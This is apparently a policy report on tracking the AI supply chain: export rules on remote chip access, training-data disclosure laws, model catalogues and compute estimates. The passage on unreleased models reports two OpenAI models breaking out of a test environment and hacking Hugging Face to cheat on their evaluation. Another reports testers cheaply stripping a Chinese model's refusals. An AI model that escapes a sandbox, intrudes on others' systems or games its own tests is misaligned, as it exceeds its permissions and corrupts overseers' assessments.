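Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent the same chip in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that US export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). BIS then issued a regulation, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

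The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. If the data centre starts serving such companies only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence then.

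"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS also uses in its January rule. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These chips would need only about 1.1 MW of IT power. About 300 of the Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site would also reach the threshold. The developer of A.X K1 started its training run with 1,024 H200s, so a Chinese company that rented a similar cluster abroad would be well over the threshold. The threshold is based on capacity, so it applies to inference as well as training.

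Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work as a single system. A provider cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and have 7,000 without putting any one data centre over the limit. Those chips would be a poor substitute for a single cluster when training a large model, but they could run models for users well enough.

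### What the rule will tell the government

Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including finding out whether anyone in the listed countries indirectly owns or controls a customer. A provider that checks only the name on the contract could easily miss that a Singaporean customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. US export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so investigators can ask for them later.

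Providers that already supplied significant compute to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." Their applications should give BIS its first list of large Chinese customers in foreign data centres, though it may include only those whose providers want to keep serving them.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Together, the licences and reports could cover nearly all the advanced chips that companies legally ship to those countries, giving a far better count than estimates from customs codes. But that count would be by location and buyer, so it would provide little information about who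 rents the chips afterwards.

The rule's biggest gap for tracking is the United States. It covers exports and chips already abroad, so it gives BIS little or no information about who rents compute in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can train a language model, and Heim and colleagues say a provider would struggle to verify that kind of detail without seeing the customer's code. BIS may have to rely on what the customer promises in its contract.

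### Arguments about the rule

BIS defends the rule as a logical extension of the existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy a cluster, it makes little sense to let the company rent an identical one in Malaysia, because either would let it train the same model. BIS is worried about models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of "dangerous export control loopholes".

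The commercial cost could be considerable. By early December SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been cancelled or delayed since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings. The delayed business may return once BIS grants licences, but BIS will decide applications case by case, so providers cannot yet know which customers they can keep.

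The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. If BIS now believes that some past rentals broke the law, a provider that applies for a licence may be giving BIS evidence against itself, a risk that discourages full disclosure. The firm also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

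The rule's origin has also drawn criticism. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS confirms the unusual authorship in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule may still be sound, but BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce a threshold that other departments chose.

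A restriction can also make compute harder to track. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Singapore, the provider has records of the developer's name, payments and chip-hours. If the developer buys smuggled chips instead, those records don't exist. Ten days after BIS released the rule, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips had gone on sale. One seller, GPU Mart, attributed a surge in sales to the rule. Sellers have an interest in exaggerating demand, so this is weak evidence of a lasting shift. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep running their models abroad, which would leave foreign providers with records of inference but not training.

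A government that mainly wants information could require providers to report their large customers without forbidding them to serve any. Providers would then have less reason to hide customers, since they could keep them. The United States could still refuse licences to Chinese companies, but the reporting duty would also cover American and European developers. The November rule reveals almost nothing about the compute those developers rent.

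## Recording what data models are trained on

Training data is the hardest part of the AI supply chain to track. A cloud provider's records show how many chip-hours a customer used, but not what data the customer trained on. Governments want to know this mainly to enforce copyright and privacy law, and partly to judge what a model may be able to do.

Training data is hard to track partly because it takes up so little space. At four bytes a token, the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train the Korean model A.X K1 would come to about 40 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. A developer can send such files abroad over the network without a customs declaration. Unlike the theft of a chip, copying a dataset leaves nothing missing from the owner's inventory.

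Developers also change the data a great deal before training on it. Many start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, then remove duplicates and low-quality text and mix the rest with books, code and licensed material. A newspaper can tell from its server logs that a crawler fetched its articles, but not whether the developer kept them after filtering.

Synthetic data, which is data generated by an AI model, is even harder to trace. A developer might have one model write a million solved maths problems and then train another model on them. The problems don't come from a website or publisher, so tracing them means finding out what the first model was trained on, which may also include synthetic data. Training on another model's outputs to copy its abilities is called distillation. A developer that distills another company's model in breach of that company's terms of use has good reason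 not to disclose it.

### What developers can record

Outsiders cannot count the tokens a model was trained on, so the records have to come from the developer. The most basic record is the amount of each type of data, measured in tokens of text, number of images, or hours of audio and video. A government has to specify whether repeats count, because a model trained twice on the same 5 trillion tokens processes 10 trillion. A copyright official needs the 5 trillion figure, while an official estimating training compute needs the 10 trillion figure.

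Repeats affect the share of synthetic data even more. Suppose 1 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the developer trains on those four times and on everything else once. Synthetic data is then 20% of the dataset but 50% of the tokens the model trained on.

For each main source, a developer can also record when it collected the data, under what licence, and whether the data includes personal information. Purchases are the easiest part to check, because both parties keep a contract and invoices. They include licences from publishers and data-labelling contracts, under which people write or grade examples for a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) names Turing and Mercor among the companies entering the labelling business. A government could ask publishers and labelling companies what they sold and to whom, then compare the answers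 with developers' records, but it could not check scraped data this way because there is no seller.

### Two disclosure laws

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU requirement comes from the AI Act of 2024, and developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has no form but lists 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), goes through them.

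| Item | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data | Number of data points; ranges allowed |
| Kinds of data | Types of content; languages | Kinds of data in the datasets |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers and their behaviour; top 10% of domains | No separate topic |
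| Licences and purchases | Whether rightsholders have licensed data, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Dates | Latest collection date; period of crawling | Collection period; whether it continues; first use |
| Personal data | Which of the developer's products supplied user data | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Type of data; which models generated it | Whether the developer used any |
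| Human-labelled data | Description in words | No separate topic |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data is protected or entirely in the public domain |
| Processing | How the developer removes illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Purpose | No field | What the data does for the system |

Neither law requires the summaries to include the share of synthetic data, the price of a licence or the value of a labelling contract. A government could not use either kind of summary to work out how much its AI industry spends on data.

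### How much the European template reveals

The EU duty applies to every general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including free and open-source models, and covers all stages of training. It does not cover documents that a model only looks up while answering, unless the model is also trained on them.

The size bands are so wide that they are almost useless to an official estimating training compute. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A.X K1, a model with 33 billion active weights and a dataset in the middle band would need between 2 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one pass through the data.

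A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, so it never has to name more than 33 text datasets. A developer that used 40 public text datasets of equal size would have to describe them in general terms but would not have to name any of them.

The list of websites, the most detailed part of the template, covers the top 10% of domains by the amount of content the developer scraped. A company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000, which probably supplied most of the text because large sites hold far more than average. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list covers only domains crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relied on it can name the archive and leave out the domains. Anyone can look up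 which sites the archive contains, but website owners won't know whether the developer kept their pages.

The template requires the least detail about licensed data. The developer ticks boxes to show whether it has licensing deals with rightsholders and what types of data they cover, but does not have to name publishers or give amounts. The European Commission kept this part short to protect trade secrets, reasoning that rightsholders already know about the contracts they have signed.

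For synthetic data, the developer must name any models on the market that generated it and link to those models' own summaries where they exist. Officials could follow these links back from model to model. They would learn much less about an unreleased model, because the developer must describe its training data only "if known" and as far as rightsholders and others need it. The synthetic-data section also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data. Using a model to rewrite a web page could count as either generating or enriching data, so two developers could report the same practice differently.

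Developers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them.

### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether particular works were in the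 training data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published a summary of their training data, a year after the duty to do so began for new models. Many others had given only sketchy information. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

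The AI Office should at least learn from these requests which companies have failed to publish summaries. A list of missing summaries is useful in itself for a tracking system, because officials can't calculate coverage without knowing how many summaries there should be.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 that people in California can use, whether free or paid. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish information about their training data, and they must do so again before each substantial update, which can include retraining or fine-tuning. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or only for operating aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

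The law requires only a "high-level" summary and does not define how detailed it must be. It also sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis cited by Popular AI identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

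In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and at the hearing on 18 November one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. A win for xAI at this stage would bring only temporary relief, because no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

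### What developers have published

OpenAI's California summary describes the training data for all of the company's systems together. It lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

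OpenAI's summary shows that the company trains on its customers' data and model-generated data, but not how much of each it uses or for which model. Because the summary combines all the systems, government officials can't tell whether model-generated data is replacing web text from one model to the next, which is probably the trend they would most want to follow.

IBM has published much more through the transparency index that Wan and colleagues compile, including the size of its training data, the mix of languages and subjects, and its licensed sources. It also reports that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The developer Writer reports that its model cost $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development, but gives no separate figure for data. Writer either spent very little on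 data or counted that spending in another category. A government that collected such figures would first have to define the cost categories.

### What independent audits have found

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's main model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge the results.

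Companies scored an average of 31% on the 12 indicators about how they acquire data and 15% on the five about the data itself, such as its size and languages. The 15% average was the lowest for any topic. Eight companies scored zero on those five indicators. IBM earned half the points awarded for them, and without IBM the average would have been about 8%. Five companies disclosed the size of their data, and only IBM disclosed its licensed sources.

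The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline, because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. The companies prepared their reports before either disclosure law applied, so the data scores are a useful baseline for testing whether the laws work.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts, audits the datasets themselves. Its paper *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traces the sources, creators and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, all used to fine-tune models after their main training. Popular dataset-hosting sites omitted the licence for about 70% of the datasets, and the error rate for licences was above 50%, partly because volunteers supply much of the documentation. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024)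 calls the documentation on Hugging Face, a widely used hosting site, "uneven and often incorrect". A developer that copied a licence from such a site into its summary could therefore report the wrong licence without knowing it.

The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined whether websites still allow AI developers to crawl them. For 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets, it tracked changes in the terms of service and in robots.txt, a file in which a site states which pages crawlers may visit. In the year to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, which means many sites forbid crawling in their terms that their robots.txt files allow.

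Governments could repeat this audit every month at little cost, because both signals are public. It would measure how much data developers have permission to collect but not how much they take, since a crawler can ignore robots.txt.

### Trade secrets and confidential reports

xAI's lawsuit calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect for their own models. This is plausible for an obscure archive that only one developer has thought to license, or for the exact proportions in which a developer mixes its sources. It is much less convincing for a category as broad as public internet data.

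Secrecy also harms people other than rivals. AI researchers and two advocacy groups told the appeal court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data, which inflates its score. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap, so a government that compares models by their test scores can't tell how far to trust those scores.

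Governments could have developers publish a short summary of their training data and give the regulator a fuller version in confidence. The confidential version could contain exact sizes, the share of each source, the full list of domains, and the parties and prices in licensing and labelling contracts. It could also explain how the developer filtered the data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure will not bring accountability while the practices and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. The EU already has part of such a scheme, because the AI Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation, including where their data came from, and show it to the AI Office on request.

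Confidential reports do little to help rightsholders directly, because they can't sue over data they don't know about. A regulator could help by answering narrow questions, such as whether a developer scraped a particular domain, without releasing the full list of domains. The European Commission already recommends that developers answer such questions themselves, but they don't have to.

Developers may also worry more about lawsuits than about competitors. Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage disclosure, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Confidentiality would not protect a developer if a court could order the report's release, so the law would have to specify who may see the report and for what purpose. Strong protection would make developers more willing to report fully, but it could hide evidence of copyright infringement from the people whose work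 was copied.

The regulator would also need to check the reports. It could draw a random sample of documents from the training data and ask the developer to show the source, collection date and licence of each. As with registered chips, if 5% of the documents lacked proper records, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of them. This would work only if the developer kept the final dataset, which neither disclosure law requires.

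## Cataloguing released models

Officials need a list of the models that should have training-data summaries to tell which summaries are missing. The list would also help them choose which new models to test, and find the affected products when someone discovers a flaw in a model. Developers announce most releases themselves, so a catalogue should cost far less than a chip registry. But the catalogue would leave out models that companies keep for internal use.

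### A minimum record

A government could use Epoch AI's database of 3,731 AI models as a template. For each item, the last column of the table gives the share of those models that have an entry, which is a rough guide to how much officials could fill in from public sources.

| Item | What to record | Filled in by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and current owner | 98% |
| Country | Country of the developer | 98% |
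| Date | Release date of each version | almost 100% |
| Form of access | Downloadable weights, programming interface or hosted service | 77% |
| Licence | Full text; limits on users and uses | partly, under form of access |
| Parent model | The model from which the developer started | 19% |
| Training compute | FLOP, with the method and a range | 38% |
| Test results | Test, score, date and who ran it | in a separate database |

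The figure for parent models is low partly because many models have none. A government's catalogue should have separate entries for "no parent" and "unknown", because a blank could mean either.

The licence needs its own field because "open" covers very different terms. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), licences that allow any use account for a shrinking share of downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face, and licences with acceptable-use policies have mostly taken their place. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Terms can change from one version to the next, so officials should save the licence text on the day of release.

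### Estimating training compute

Most developers do not disclose training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains two main ways to work it out:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

The first formula is the rule of thumb used earlier. A model's parameters are mostly its weights. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30–50% in large training runs.

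Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, is old but unusually well documented. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format it used. Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation:

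1,720,320 × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two formulas' results differ by only 9%, but they differ much more for a more recent open-weight model, SK Telecom's A.X K1. The first formula gave the earlier estimate of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies only 10–15% utilisation. At the typical 30–50%, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two to five times as much. The gap may arise because the 73 days of training included interruptions, or because SK Telecom did part of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, at half the speed.

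A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token, so an official who entered all 519 billion into the first formula would get an answer almost 16 times too high. The published number of tokens may also leave out later training, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its better answers. Epoch AI still prefers this formula when it has the details, because utilisation is usually a guess. Only 63 of its 3,731 entries record utilisation.

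If a developer discloses neither tokens nor chips, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may score better than its own compute would suggest, so this method could overestimate its compute. Researchers can't use such estimates to study how compute affects test scores without circular reasoning.

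Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that there is a 90% chance the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 is labelled speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. A government should publish the range with every estimate, especially when a legal duty depends on it.

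Epoch AI includes the parent model's compute in the total for a derived model, so officials who simply add these figures up will count the parent's compute again for each derivative.

### Three sources and their biases

Epoch AI accepts a model if reliable documents show that it exists and that someone trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* says that prominent releases are usually added within days, while others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and thinner for specialised fields such as audio. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute, so small versions that run on a laptop may be missing.

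Secrecy also makes it hard to identify the largest training runs. Epoch AI's overview lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The overview links to polling from July 2026, so it was updated about a year after that release. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so developers have very likely finished larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate. An official could easily misread the unchanged record as a sign that growth has slowed.

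Hugging Face has far more models, about 1.86 million in mid-2025, because anyone can upload one. Many are experiments that few people use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that only 49% of the models it examined had a tag for their main task, although the untagged ones appeared to be mostly experimental or inactive. The site is a poor source on models without downloadable weights, which include most of the leading American ones.

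Hugging Face's download counts measure file requests, not users. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same model every hour adds 24 a day. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

China has the closest thing to an official catalogue. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to file any generative AI service that they offer to the public and that could influence public opinion. The regulator publishes each service's name, company, province, filing number and filing date. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown since.

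The Chinese register is a list of services, so it omits models that companies use only internally or offer only abroad. It also doesn't record a model's training compute or parent model. However, an app that relies on a registered model must display that model's name and filing number, so users and officials can see which model the product uses. American officials are now struggling to get this information.

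### Rebuilding family trees

Developers often start from someone else's open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights), quantize it (store the weights in fewer bits) or merge it with another model. On Hugging Face, the uploader can name the original model and the type of change.

To rebuild a family tree, researchers download these details for every model and link each parent to its children. They then follow the links back to a model with no parent. A merged model has at least two parents, so some families are networks rather than trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) did this for the 1.86 million models and found that members of a family resemble one another significantly. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*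 (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with about as many models and 3.02 million recorded links.

Officials need to know every model in a release's chain of derivation, because 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model and a German company quantizes the result, a catalogue that records only the German model's immediate parent would list the American model and miss the Chinese developer.

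Uploaders can leave out the parent model, so researchers have to fill gaps. One clue is the configuration file, which lists features that fine-tuning usually leaves unchanged, such as the number of layers. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent will also have matching files, so a match suggests that models are related without showing which came from which. Officials can also compare the weights, which normally stay close to the parent's. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four trained annotators checked models by hand and read papers and code where the descriptions were inadequate. A ministry would probably need a few annotators too.

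None of these methods works well for distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. The two models need not share any weights or architecture, so the link becomes known only if the developer discloses it or the other company detects the copying. Outsiders also cannot compare weights when a company sells access to a product but keeps the weights private.

### Chinese models in American products

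On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen wanted to know how far the US economy depends on these models and found their use hard to track, so the investigation is a good test of what a catalogue can do for a government.

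Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes the first part of the House report. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

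Neither figure separates American users from the rest, so neither measures American dependence. OpenRouter's ranking also counts only the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, so it leaves out companies that run a Chinese model on their own servers or buy directly from OpenAI.

The chairmen therefore asked three companies for documents and briefings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from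 most of the others almost immediately.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in trade statistics or in a survey of spending on foreign software.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. A catalogue based on announcements would have listed Composer 2 as an American model with no parent model.

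These cases show that large American companies use Chinese models for real work, but not how common this is. The chairmen chose the companies and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". That could be true even with 80,000 exchanges a day on Qwen, but nobody outside Airbnb can check without knowing its total use.

The report also describes an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, that refused about 95% of the requests in a test of its safeguards. For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. Officials should therefore record test results for the specific version tested and never assume that they also apply to models derived from it.

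### The recommendations and their critics

The foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. A downloaded model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

One group of the report's 12 recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", includes a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets and software used to build an AI product. The chairmen also want the federal government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and bar the Chinese models from government contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington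 think tank, supported the report in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), arguing that companies will ignore security to save money.

Criticism has mostly come from opponents of restrictions. In July 2026, before the report, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked policymakers to avoid premature limits on open-weight models. They argued that open weights increase competition and let defenders study and repair weaknesses (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), but conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs among their benefits (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*,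 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

These objections are stronger against a ban than against a bill of materials, which leaves companies free to use any model. The record would also be useful to people with different views on China. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). To comply, an agency has to know which of its products contain a DeepSeek model or something derived from one.

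The Trump administration is considering a broader measure that would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hope publicity will discourage the practice, according to AsiaOne. This is a bad way to collect data because a company that expects embarrassment has a reason to define its use narrowly. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A rule would have to specify whether such a model still counts as Chinese. A confidential survey that asked for the original model, regardless of later changes, would probably get more complete answers.

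### Collecting usage data after release

A release record can't show how many people use a downloaded model or what they use it for. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments request this information from the companies that have it. Model hosts, which run models for customers, could report how much inference they do, broken down by industry and region. Application developers could report what people use their applications for, such as screening job applicants, and how far the AI can use tools such as a web browser.

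Such a scheme could capture some use of open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models through American service providers, which could in principle report how many tokens each model processes. If a company rents chips and installs the model itself, the cloud provider can see the chip-hours but may not know which model is running. If the company owns the machines, only it knows which model it runs and how much.

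Governments could therefore combine reports from hosts with a survey of businesses. The US Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, and it could add a question about which model families they run on their own or rented machines. Hosts would report all other use, which would avoid counting the same tokens twice. DoorDash's cut-off of $5,000 per model family would be a sensible starting point, since it leaves out brief experiments. The survey should also ask how long it would take to replace each model, because a count alone can overstate dependence. DoorDash counted 25 model families, but its answer about replacing them suggests that only one would be hard to give up.

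Participation could be voluntary or compulsory. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can also compel businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary schemes are quicker to start and easier to change, but the companies that join may differ from those that don't.

Usage volumes do little to help find misuse, because an attacker may need very few tokens. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An attack like this would barely show up in national token counts. Stein and colleagues want governments to prioritize incident reports that they can link to data on how people use AI. If those reports also included the model's name and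 version, officials could look up related models in the catalogue and warn the companies that use them.

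## Requiring developers to report training runs and unreleased models

A catalogue of public releases misses the most capable models. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The leading laboratories also use unreleased models in their own research, so they may already be using a model that no outsider has tested to build the next one.

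Models can also do harm while developers are still testing them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

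A cloud provider's records can show that a customer is using a lot of chips. But only the developer knows what it plans to train or what its unreleased models can do, so several governments have tried to require developers to report this.

### Six reporting duties

| Law | Trigger | What developers report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences | Training activities, who holds the weights, safety-test results | Continuing | Commerce Department | Under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
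| US quarterly rule (proposed September 2024) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster, now or within six months | Activities and plans; answers to follow-up questions | Every quarter; answers within 30 days | BIS | Under the Defense Production Act | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated compute and the method | Two weeks | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
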